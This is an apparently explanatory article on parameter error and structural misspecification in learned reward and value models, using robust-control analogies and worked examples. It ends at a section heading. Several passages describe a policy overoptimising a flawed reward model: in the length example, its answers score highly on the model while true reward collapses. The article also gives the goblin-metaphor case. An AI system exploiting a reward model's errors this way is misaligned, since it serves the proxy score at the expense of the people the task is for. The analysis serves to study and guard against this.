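# Parameter Error and Structural Misspecification in Learned Reward and Value Models

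## What are the two ways in which a learned reward or value model can be wrong?

A reward model is a learned function that scores what an AI system does. Developers train one when they want a system to improve at something people can recognise but cannot write down as a rule, such as giving a helpful answer. They then train the system to earn high scores. A value model instead predicts how much reward will follow from the system's current situation. Both models are estimated from limited data, and training a system against them passes their errors on to it.

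A learned reward or value model can be wrong in two ways. Parameter error occurs when there is too little data, or the data is too noisy, to determine the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. More data reduces this error. Structural error, or structural misspecification, occurs when no setting of the parameters would make the model match the truth, so more data of the same kind doesn't help. Robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for machines that can't be modeled exactly, has long treated the two separately, with different mathematics and safeguards for each. The distinction matters for reward models because a safeguard against parameter error may do nothing about structural error.

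### Reward models and preference data

Most reward models for language models learn from comparisons. Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that a judge preferred and a response $y_l$ that the judge rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy, drawn from many places and often labelled by other language models rather than people.

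Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden reward $r$ and makes the chance of a preference depend on the gap between two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give an even chance. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. To fit a reward model $r_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, developers look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

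$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

The function $r_\theta$ is typically a pretrained language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. If they train only the new layer, training reduces to logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes.

Only differences in reward enter the formula. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this result as a formal proposition. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and a preference-trained reward model can be right or wrong only about the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt.

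### Optimising against the score

Once they have a reward model, developers adjust the policy, the rule by which the system produces responses. They rarely maximise the score alone, because the policy would then drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model's behaviour before the optimisation began:

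$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses the new policy produces. The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big),$$

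where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A response that the reference policy would never give stays impossible, but a rare one with a mistakenly high score can become common when $\tau$ is small.

Best-of-n reaches for high scores without any retraining. The system draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score:

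$$y^* = \arg\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,n\}} r(x,y_i), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x).$$

This moves the output only a modest distance from the reference. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists among known results that the KL divergence is at most $\log n - 1 + 1/n$. The bound is 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; not Liu, Shi and Sun's survey of the same title), the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each answer, often rely on related techniques.

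### Value models

A score for a finished piece of work does not tell an agent which of its hundreds of steps helped. A value model, also called a critic, fills that gap. For a policy $\pi$ and a state $s$ (for a language model, the text so far), the quantity it estimates is the expected sum of future rewards,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big],$$

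where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Developers fit the critic $V_\phi$ by minimising the squared difference $(V_\phi(s_t)-\hat V_t)^2$. As Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, set out, the target $\hat V_t$ can be the reward that actually followed, or a mixture of observed rewards and the critic's own later predictions. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early training on human preferences, then compares what happened after an action with what the critic predicted, and makes actions that beat the prediction more likely.

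A value model can be wrong even when the reward is correct. For example, a program can check mathematical answers without error while the value model wrongly estimates how often a half-finished solution will lead to a correct answer.

### Where developers use them in 2026

Training for mathematics and code can often rely on automatic checks of the result, but learned judges are still used where no such check exists. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it has dropped reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, it uses a generative reward model, in which the language model itself evaluates the work on data built around written criteria. DeepSeek also trains this judging ability by reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports similar criteria in the training or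 data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, which developers document only in part. These judges are still learned functions, so both kinds of error still apply to them.

Small faults in a reward can affect the answers users see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. That signal scored answers containing those words higher than other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

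The use of critics has been less steady. Open-source developers largely abandoned them after DeepSeek-R1, whose training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same prompt and needs no value model. Interest has revived with long tasks, because repeated attempts at them take a lot of compute. *T1* (2026) describes an agent that works in a computer terminal. Its developers first tried GRPO, measured the same held-out score of 51.7% at both checkpoints they tested, and then chose PPO with a full-size critic. Across more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, while GRPO often caught up or overtook it when each update used many. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also reports that methods with a critic learn from fewer samples. In robotics, *Learning while Deploying* (Wang,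 Li and colleagues, 2026) used learned value models to improve a single policy across a fleet of 16 two-armed robots, which reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks such as restocking groceries and brewing tea.

### Splitting the error

Write $r^*$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the fitted model. Between them stands a third function, $r^\circ$, the best-in-class model: the one that the fitting procedure would reach with unlimited data from the training distribution. Adding and subtracting it gives

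$$\underbrace{r^* - \hat r}_{\text{total error}} \;=\; \underbrace{(r^* - r^\circ)}_{\text{structural error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(r^\circ - \hat r)}_{\text{parameter error}}.$$

The equation is algebraically trivial, but it is useful because parameter error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of examples $N$ grows, while structural error does not depend on $N$. The same equation holds for a value model with $V^\pi$ in place of $r^*$. Control engineers have long used this split. For instance, *Quantifying the Error in Estimated Transfer Functions* (Goodwin, Gevers and Ninness, 1992) calls the structural part bias error and the parameter part variance error.

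Which parameters are "best" depends on the training data. When no model in the class can match the truth everywhere, fitting favours accuracy on the cases that appear most often in the data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore distinguishes the parameters that ordinary fitting approaches as the dataset grows from those it approaches when the comparisons are reweighted to resemble the current policy's outputs. If the model class is misspecified, the two can differ however much data is collected.

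### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true reward of a response depends only on its length $l$, in some convenient unit, and equals $2l - l^2$. The reward rises with length to a peak of 1 at $l = 1$, then falls as padding is added, reaching 0 at $l = 2$ and −3 at $l = 3$. The training data are 10,000 responses with lengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, each response has a numerical score instead of a comparison. The score is the true reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward model is a straight line, $a + bl$, fitted by least squares.

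With unlimited data the fit would settle on the line $1/6 + l$. Its structural error is therefore

$$(2l - l^2) - (1/6 + l) = l - l^2 - 1/6,$$

which equals −1/6 at both ends of the training range and +1/12 in the middle. The line is never off by more than 0.17 on any length it has seen. On fresh scores from the same range its mean squared error would be about 0.256, against 0.250 for the true function itself, and few developers would worry about a difference of 2%.

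At $l = 3$ the line predicts 3.17, and the truth is −3. How uncertain would the fit look there? If someone collected 10,000 new scores and refitted the line, again and again, the predictions at length $l$ would scatter with a standard deviation of roughly

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{10{,}000}}\sqrt{1 + \frac{(l-1/2)^2}{1/12}},$$

where 1/2 is the mean of the training lengths and 1/12 their variance. At $l = 3$ this comes to $0.005 \times \sqrt{76}$, or about 0.04. The refitted lines all agree closely on an answer that is wrong by 6.17, some 140 times their spread. A hundred times more data would cut the spread tenfold and leave the 6.17 untouched.

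Adding a quadratic term lets the model take the form $a + bl + cl^2$. The model class then contains the true function, so the structural error is zero everywhere, and the only error left at $l = 3$ is parameter error. The prediction there is about −3, with a standard error near 0.42, and this time more data reduces the error.

| Model | Scores | Typical prediction at $l=3$ | Spread between refits | Structural error |
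|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10,000 | 3.17 | 0.04 | −6.17 |
| Straight line | 1,000,000 | 3.17 | 0.004 | −6.17 |
| Quadratic | 10,000 | −3 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | −3 | 0.04 | 0 |

The quadratic model is better but has wider error bars at $l = 3$, so anyone who chose between the two by the width of those error bars would choose the line. The training scores contain evidence against the line, since the fitted quadratic coefficient is about −1 with a standard error of 0.07, but only someone who thinks to add the quadratic term would find it. Neural networks can fit far more shapes than a line can, and their remaining structural error comes mostly from other sources, such as wrong assumptions about how judges choose.

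The fitted line's error at $l = 3$ matters only if the system writes answers that long, and optimisation can make it do so. Suppose the reference policy's answer lengths are normally distributed, with the same mean (0.5) and variance (1/12) as the training data, and ignore the small chance of a negative length. Maximising the line's score under the KL penalty raises the mean length by $1/(12\tau)$ and leaves the variance unchanged. With $\tau = 1/6$, the mean length becomes 1 and the average true reward rises from 0.67 to 0.92, the highest value any such shift can achieve. With a weaker penalty, $\tau = 1/30$, the mean length becomes 3, and the average score on the fitted line is 3.17 while the average true reward is −3.08. This is overoptimisation, which means optimising a learned reward past the point where the true objective stops improving or gets worse.

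Different training data would also have changed the outcome, even with the same model class. If the lengths had covered the range from 0 to 3 evenly, the best line would have been $1.5 - l$, which slopes the other way and favours short answers. That line is still structurally wrong, by as much as 1.5 at the ends of the range, but it would not have led the policy to write ever longer responses.

In real reward models, the relationship between length and score is curved. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on 30,000 samples from a public dataset of dialogues, then fitted a small network to predict each score from length alone. Scores rose almost in a straight line for short responses, flattened for longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. Earlier corrections for length had often assumed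 a straight line, for example by subtracting a fixed amount per unit of length. The curve describes only the reward models' scores, because the experiment did not measure how true quality varies with length.

### Label noise and lengths without data

Noise in the labels can also look like model error, but it belongs to neither term of the decomposition. In the example, even the exact function $2l - l^2$ would miss individual scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, because the scores themselves vary. Preference labels are noisy too. When two answers differ by a true reward of 1, a Bradley–Terry judge picks the worse one 27% of the time, so a perfect reward model would agree with only 73% of the labels on such pairs. More data does not make the judges more consistent, but it averages out their inconsistency, so noise slows the estimation of the parameters without putting a lower limit on their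 error.

This holds only for random mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. Such disagreements average out, but if many annotators share a preference for confidence, a reward model fitted to their labels will converge on that preference.

The other complication is that the training data do not determine the reward outside the range they cover. For example, the true reward might instead follow $2l - l^2$ up to $l = 1$ and then stay at 1 because readers stop reading. The reward at $l = 3$ would then be 1 instead of −3. The two possible reward functions are identical between 0 and 1, so no number of scores from that range could distinguish them. The quadratic model's standard error of 0.42 does not account for this possibility, because it is calculated on the assumption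 that the same parabola continues beyond the data.

A class flexible enough to contain both functions has no structural error whichever is true, because some setting of its parameters is exactly right. Unlimited data from the training range would still not identify that setting. The two functions tie for the best fit, so the starting values of the parameters or a built-in bias toward smooth functions, rather than the data, determine which one is learned. Refitted models may then disagree at $l = 3$ however many scores they share, or agree there because they all have the same built-in bias. For preference data, *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise states that the inferred reward is underdetermined outside the coverage of the data.

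Liu, Kioumourtzoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate Uncertainty Estimation and Decomposition in Ensemble Learning*, call the noise in the labels aleatoric uncertainty and divide the rest, epistemic uncertainty, into a parametric and a structural part. They also say epistemic uncertainty should grow in regions the training data leave unexplored. The straight line's spread does grow, and at $l = 3$ it is more than four times its value at $l = 1$, but at 0.04 it is still far too small to serve as a warning.

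## How does robust control separate uncertain parameters from unmodelled dynamics?

Control engineers call the system they want to control, such as an aircraft or a chemical reactor, the plant. A controller is the device or program that sets the plant's input. In feedback control, it also measures the plant's output and corrects the input whenever the output departs from the desired value, called the reference. To design a controller, engineers need a mathematical model of the plant, which is always somewhat wrong.

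For a linear plant the usual model is a transfer function. If a sine wave goes into a stable linear plant, a sine wave of the same frequency eventually comes out, with a different height and a shift in time. The transfer function $G(s)$ records both changes. At frequency $\omega$, the magnitude of the complex number $G(j\omega)$, where $j=\sqrt{-1}$, gives the amplification, and its angle gives the shift in degrees of a cycle. For example, a plant with input $u$ and output $y$ that obeys the equation $\dot y = -y + 2u$ has the transfer function

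$$G(s) = \frac{2}{s+1}.$$

At 1 radian per second, this plant amplifies the wave by a factor of 1.41 and delays it by 45°. At 16.1 radians per second, it shrinks the wave to 12% of its height and delays it by 86°. The delay stays below 90° at every frequency.

### Unknown coefficients and missing dynamics

Under parametric uncertainty, the engineer assumes the form of the equation is right but doesn't know its exact coefficients. For example, the plant might be $b/(s+a)$, where only the ranges of $a$ and $b$ are known. Schuster (2020), in *Uncertainty and Robustness for SISO Systems*, writes each unknown coefficient as $\alpha = \bar\alpha(1 + r\Delta)$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the middle of the range, $r$ is its relative half-width and $\Delta$ is any real number between −1 and 1.

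Even small errors of this kind can do damage. One example in NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) is a plant that vibrates at 13 radians per second with almost no damping. One controller deals with the vibration by responding weakly at high frequencies, and the loop stays stable even if the vibration's frequency and damping are each up to 63% off. Another controller uses a notch filter, which blocks signals close to 13 radians per second. That loop reaches the edge of instability if the vibration is at 12.5 radians per second instead, an error of less than 4%.

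Unmodelled dynamics are parts of the plant's behaviour that the equation leaves out altogether. According to FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*, a textbook chapter summary, engineers omit them either because they do not know about them or because they want a simple model. Since the engineer cannot list the missing terms, the usual approach is to limit their total effect:

$$G_p(s) = G(s)\big(1 + w(s)\Delta(s)\big), \qquad |\Delta(j\omega)| \le 1 \ \text{ at every } \omega.$$

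Here $G_p$ is a possible true plant, $|w(j\omega)|$ is the largest relative error the engineer allows for at frequency $\omega$, and $\Delta$ can be any stable transfer function within the limit. The bound $w$ is usually small at low frequencies and large at high ones. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese point out in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that the set of possible plants contains models of arbitrarily high order, so it is far larger than any set with only a few unknown coefficients.

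Suppose the engineer's model is $2/(s+1)$ but the real plant has a further factor:

$$P(s) = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

At 1 radian per second the extra factor differs from 1 by about 13%, and the simple model is nearly right. The difference is 85% at 8 radians per second, passes 100% at 10.7 and reaches 113% at 16.1. At 16.1 radians per second the real plant delays a sine wave by 180°. The delay of $b/(s+a)$ never reaches 90° for any positive $a$ and $b$, so this error is structural. Schuster shows that when the bound exceeds 100% at some frequency, the set includes plants that do not respond at all at that frequency, so tight control there is impossible.

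### The words "structured" and "structural"

Control engineers use "structured" in two ways. Schuster notes that some use "structured" for parametric uncertainty and "unstructured" for uncertainty lumped into a single bounded perturbation. Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, also calls uncertainty structured when several perturbations act at known places in the plant. Each perturbation may have an unknown form and be limited only in size. The matrix that combines them has the perturbations as blocks along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It is clearer to call this arrangement block-diagonal and to keep "structured" for uncertainty over a specified family of models.

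The terms are also easy to confuse, because robust control represents structural error as unstructured uncertainty. "Structural" means that the error is in the form of the model, while "unstructured" means that the engineer assumes little about that error. Decision theory has a similar pair of terms, structured and unstructured models.

### The small-gain condition

A limit on size alone is enough to guarantee stability, thanks to the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966. Divide the feedback loop into the unknown part $\Delta$ and everything else, $M$, which includes the model, the controller and the bound $w$. Suppose $M$ and $\Delta$ are each stable. A signal that goes once round the loop comes back multiplied by both. The loop is stable if every trip shrinks the signal:

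$$|M(j\omega)|\,|\Delta(j\omega)| < 1 \quad \text{at every } \omega.$$

The condition does not depend on the form of $\Delta$ or on whether the returning signal is in step with the original. NASA also gives the converse, that if the peak of $|M|$ is above 1, some stable $\Delta$ smaller than 1 makes the loop unstable. An engineer who wants a weaker condition therefore has to assume more about $\Delta$.

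For the relative error defined above, the condition becomes $|w(j\omega)\,T(j\omega)| < 1$, where $T$ is the closed-loop response from reference to output, computed with the model. The controller must therefore respond weakly at frequencies where the model is poor.

Suppose the controller feeds back $-K$ times the output, with $K$ fixed. On the simple model, every positive $K$ is safe because disturbances die away at the rate $1+2K$. On the real plant, which includes the extra factor, the loop becomes unstable once $K$ passes 17.03 and starts to oscillate at 16.1 radians per second. An engineer who knows only the size of the extra factor's deviation from 1 at each frequency can still apply the small-gain condition. Here $T(s) = 2K/(s+1+2K)$, and the condition guarantees stability up to $K = 17.02$, so not knowing the factor's form barely lowers the limit on $K$.

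The agreement is rarely that close. In an example from Schuster, the engineer derives the bound $w$ from a single "extreme" plant. The small-gain condition then allows a controller gain of up to 0.31, although the loop with that plant stays stable up to 0.58. The loss of speed can be much larger. Dahleh and colleagues design a controller for a flexible beam using a model that treats the beam as rigid. In that model the loop settles within about a third of a second, but the controller works badly in practice because it responds fast enough to excite the beam's bending. A second design meets the small-gain condition for a bound that covers the bending, and takes on the order of a hundred seconds to settle.

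### Using knowledge of where the errors are

When a plant has several inputs and outputs, $M$ and $\Delta$ are matrices. The size of each is its largest singular value, $\bar\sigma$, which is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The test that compares $\bar\sigma(M)$ with 1 allows for every $\Delta$ up to a given size, including those in which an error in one channel affects another. If the engineer knows that such cross-channel effects cannot occur, the test is stricter than necessary.

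Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, introduced a measure that uses this knowledge, the structured singular value $\mu$. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it as

$$\mu_{\boldsymbol\Delta}(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta) : \Delta \in \boldsymbol\Delta,\ \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}},$$

where $\boldsymbol\Delta$ is the set of perturbations with the permitted block-diagonal form. If none of them makes the determinant zero, $\mu$ is 0. A zero determinant means that a signal can keep circulating in the loop with no input from outside, which is the edge of instability. So $\mu$ is one divided by the size of the smallest permitted perturbation that takes the loop to that edge.

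A small example shows how much the structure can matter. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 & 0 \\ 0 & \delta_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying out gives $\det(I - M\Delta) = 1 - \delta_1\delta_2$. This is zero only when $\delta_1\delta_2 = 1$, so at least one of the two errors must have size 1 or more. The structured singular value is therefore 1. The largest singular value of $M$ is 10, so a test that ignores the structure guarantees stability only for perturbations smaller than 0.1. That figure is correct for unrestricted matrices, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is 0.1 in the lower left corner makes the determinant zero. But that entry connects the first channel to the second, which a diagonal $\Delta$ rules out.

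Replacing 10 and 0.1 with 1,000 and 0.001 leaves $\mu$ at 1 but raises the largest singular value to 1,000. Packard and Doyle note that such simple bounds on $\mu$ can be arbitrarily far apart.

A change of units closes the gap in this example. If the engineer measures the signals of one channel in units ten times larger, the entries 10 and 0.1 both become 1, and so does the largest singular value, while a diagonal $\Delta$ is unchanged. Software that estimates $\mu$ searches for the rescaling that gives the lowest upper bound. It computes bounds because finding $\mu$ exactly is NP-hard in general, as Lall (2001) notes in *Summary and conclusions*, so no known method is fast for every large problem. Doyle reported that when every block was complex-valued, as it is for unmodelled dynamics, the upper and lower bounds had never differed by more than about 15%. With more than one real parameter,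 the upper bound could be far above the true value, so unknown coefficients are harder to handle in this respect than unmodelled dynamics.

Whether a structural assumption is safe depends on the plant. NASA analyses a system with two inputs in which the second input strongly affects the first output. If an error in one channel can affect the other, a perturbation of size 0.196 is enough to destabilise the loop. If the gain and timing of each input can vary only separately, the loop tolerates almost any variation that does not reverse an input's sign. The dangerous perturbation creates a path from the first input to the second output, so the engineer has to judge whether such a path could physically exist.

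### The Rohrs experiment

The calculation with $K$ assumed a fixed controller. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while it runs, to handle a plant whose coefficients are unknown in advance. By 1980 several research groups had proved that such controllers were stable, assuming the engineer knew certain facts about the form of the plant's equation. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happens when that assumption fails.

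They assumed a first-order plant and simulated the plant $P(s)$ given above, with its extra factor. The controller set the input to

$$u = k_r r + k_y y,$$

where $r$ is the reference, and adjusted both parameters continuously:

$$\dot k_r = -e\,r, \qquad \dot k_y = -e\,y.$$

The error $e$ is the difference between the measured output and the output of a reference model, which represents the behaviour the designer wants. Each parameter therefore moves in the direction that should reduce the error. The starting values, $k_r = 1.14$ and $k_y = -0.65$, give a stable loop on the real plant if nothing changes them. The revised version that Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published under the same title includes these runs:

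| Reference $r$ | Disturbance added to the output | Length of plotted run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | 20 s | unstable |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | none | 20 s | no instability seen |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | 72 s | unstable |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | 560 s | unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | 1,120 s | unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's delay makes the system unstable. The reference puts a wave of that frequency into both the error and the signals that multiply it in the adaptation rule. If one of those signals is $b + c\sin\omega_0 t$ and the error is $a\sin(\omega_0 t+\phi)$, the integral of their product contains the term $\tfrac12 ac\,t\cos\phi$, which grows steadily with time. The parameters grow with it, and the controller feeds an ever larger wave into the plant. If the plant were first-order, its delay would stay below 90°, as the stability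 proofs required, and the extra input would counteract the error. The real plant returns the correction half a cycle late, so it adds to the error. The output diverged while the parameters were still at values that would have kept the system stable in a fixed controller.

The runs with a disturbance at 8 radians per second or a constant disturbance failed more slowly. The controller cannot remove the disturbance completely, so part of it remains in both $e$ and the measured $y$. Their product then includes the square of what remains, which is never negative, so $k_y$ keeps falling. The loop on the real plant becomes unstable when $k_y$ falls past about −17, although a first-order plant would be stable for every positive $K=-k_y$.

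The run with a constant disturbance of 3 is simple enough to work out by hand. The measured output is about $3/(1+2K)$, so $K$ grows at the rate $9/(1+2K)^2$ and takes about 800 seconds to go from 0.65 to 17. This is consistent with the long run that Rohrs and colleagues needed to show the failure. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. They found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving the remaining disturbance makes the failure take four times as long.

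The slow failure required both kinds of error. The drifting parameter would have been harmless if the model structure had been right, and the loop would have stayed stable even with the wrong structure if $k_y$ had been fixed at −0.65. Instead, the adaptation rule moved the parameter to values at which the missing factor mattered, and the output showed little sign of this. In the run with the disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output appeared to have settled into a steady oscillation while $k_y$ was still drifting.

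In the 1983 report, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive controllers with confidence, because "instability can result with high probability". The 1985 version limits this conclusion to the algorithms in their published form, applied to plants with unmodelled dynamics. It recommends using these algorithms only where engineers can guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

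### Åström's reply and later guarantees

In a commentary printed after the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström, a specialist in adaptive control, accepted the simulations but thought the explanation incomplete. He attributed much of the trouble to uninformative data. A constant reference can determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. On this plant, every pair with $k_r = \tfrac12 - k_y$ makes the steady output equal to a constant reference. The pairs $(1.5, -1)$ and $(17.5, -17)$ therefore fit the data equally well, and a small disturbance can push the parameters along that line until the loop fails. Åström recommended a reference that varies slowly enough for the model to be accurate and strongly enough to outweigh the disturbances. If the reference is not informative, the engineer can follow the rule "don't fit a model to bad data" by adding a test signal or stopping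 adaptation.

Rohrs and colleagues had already noted that the input must vary at frequencies where the model is accurate. A constant plus a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second counts as informative by the usual measure, yet it was one of the inputs that destabilised the loop. They warned that even with variation at the right frequencies, the controller may tolerate only an extremely small amount of model error. The two explanations are compatible, because poor data let the parameters drift and the unmodelled dynamics made the loop unstable at some of the values they could reach.

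Later work limited the wandering directly. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use a rule called projection, which adapts the parameters as usual but keeps them inside a region fixed in advance. They prove that every signal stays bounded, from any starting state of the plant, if

$$4\,\beta_m\,\beta_\eta\,\theta_{\max}\,\lambda_{\max} < 1.$$

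The number $\theta_{\max}$ limits the feedback parameters, and $\lambda_{\max}$ limits the plant's unknown input gain. The number $\beta_\eta$ is larger when the unmodelled dynamics respond strongly to the input or die away slowly, and $\beta_m$ is a similar quantity for the reference model. Doubling the parameters' allowed range therefore halves the $\beta_\eta$ that the guarantee covers. The proof assumes that the controller can measure the plant's whole state, which it could not do in the Rohrs experiment. For time delays, the condition is much more restrictive and essentially requires the plant to be stable without control.

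Hussain's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, derives stability margins that engineers can calculate and that hold from any starting point, again for plants whose state they can measure. It also shows that adaptation beats a fixed controller when the effect of the unmodelled dynamics is small enough for the controller to learn the unknown coefficients. Nguyen, at NASA's Ames Research Center, revisited the Rohrs example with a different modification of the adaptation rule. For linear plants, this modification lets engineers analyse the loop with ordinary transfer functions in the limit of very fast adaptation.

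### What carries over to reward models

The true reward corresponds to the plant, and the learned reward model corresponds to the engineer's model. Uncertainty about the reward model's fitted parameters resembles uncertainty about the coefficients of a known equation, while the gap between the true reward and the best model in its class resembles unmodelled dynamics. Distance from the training data corresponds to frequency. The straight line fitted to short responses was accurate for those and badly wrong for long ones, just as the first-order plant model was good at 1 radian per second and useless at 16.1. The penalty for leaving the reference policy acts like a cautious controller by keeping the system close to where its model is accurate.

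Anderson (2005) explains in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* that a model identified from a plant's behaviour is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change that an adaptive algorithm recommends may cause instability. Similarly, a reward model fitted to the outputs of one policy may no longer be valid once optimisation changes that policy.

The bound on unstructured error also has a counterpart. If the reward model is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon(x,y)$, then for any policy $\pi$

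$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\varepsilon],$$

whatever form the error takes. As in control, the guarantee is only as good as the bound, and a bound on reward error is harder to justify. Dahleh and colleagues note that almost all physical systems respond less and less as the frequency rises, which partly makes up for poor models there. The error of a reward model need not fade in this way. In the example, the straight line's error keeps growing with length. Responses also have no single natural ordering like frequency along which a developer could measure the error and extrapolate.

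A larger difference is that feedback control measures the plant's real output. If a plant's gain is 20% lower than the model predicts, the output without feedback is also 20% lower. With feedback and a loop gain of 9 (the product of the controller's gain and the model's), it is only 2.4% lower, because the controller responds to the shortfall. Most training against a reward model has no such correction, since the policy receives the score $\hat r$ and nothing measures $r^*$ during optimisation. Developers can collect new judgements of the current policy's outputs, but these arrive late and contain any bias the judges share. Tasks with automatic checks are closer to the control setting, but even there, measuring the output doesn't guarantee safety. The controller in the Rohrs experiment measured the real plant's output throughout, with only a disturbance added to the measurement, and still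 became unstable.

The other difference is that a plant's missing dynamics do not depend on the controller's objective. The small-gain theorem uses the worst-case $\Delta$ to prove a guarantee, but the real plant's $\Delta$ is usually less harmful. Optimisation, by contrast, moves a policy towards responses with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one of them by 1. With a penalty strength of $\tau = 0.1$, the exact solution to the training objective makes the overrated response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. A worst-case assumption that would be too pessimistic for an aircraft can therefore be realistic for a heavily optimised policy.

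## Where does structural error in reward models come from?

The straight line fitted to short answers failed because it could not follow a curve. Large neural networks can approximate almost any function of their inputs, so it may seem that reward models built from them have no structural error. But flexibility only helps a network match its training labels. Suppose judges choose response $y_1$ over $y_2$ a fraction $q$ of the time. If a network is flexible enough to match every such fraction, fitting it to unlimited data with the Bradley–Terry formula gives

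$$r^\circ(x,y_1) - r^\circ(x,y_2) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The learned difference in reward equals the true difference only if the judges' choices follow the assumed formula with the true reward in it. If they don't, a larger network and more comparisons of the same kind won't remove the error.

Structural error has four main sources. The network may be too small, or may lack an input that the reward depends on. The formula used to model people's choices may describe them badly. A single reward function may have to fit people or situations that differ. The judges may make the same mistake repeatedly.

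### Limited capacity and missing inputs

Reward models are sometimes much smaller than the models whose outputs they score. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 system, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*).

Adding parameters to a reward model cannot make up for information missing from its inputs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is, and the judge prefers an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. In 2017, Zuma would have been the correct answer. If a dataset covered both periods and the reward model did not receive the date, it could at best learn a compromise between the two. A network of any size would learn the same compromise unless its inputs included the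 date.

### A wrong model of how people choose

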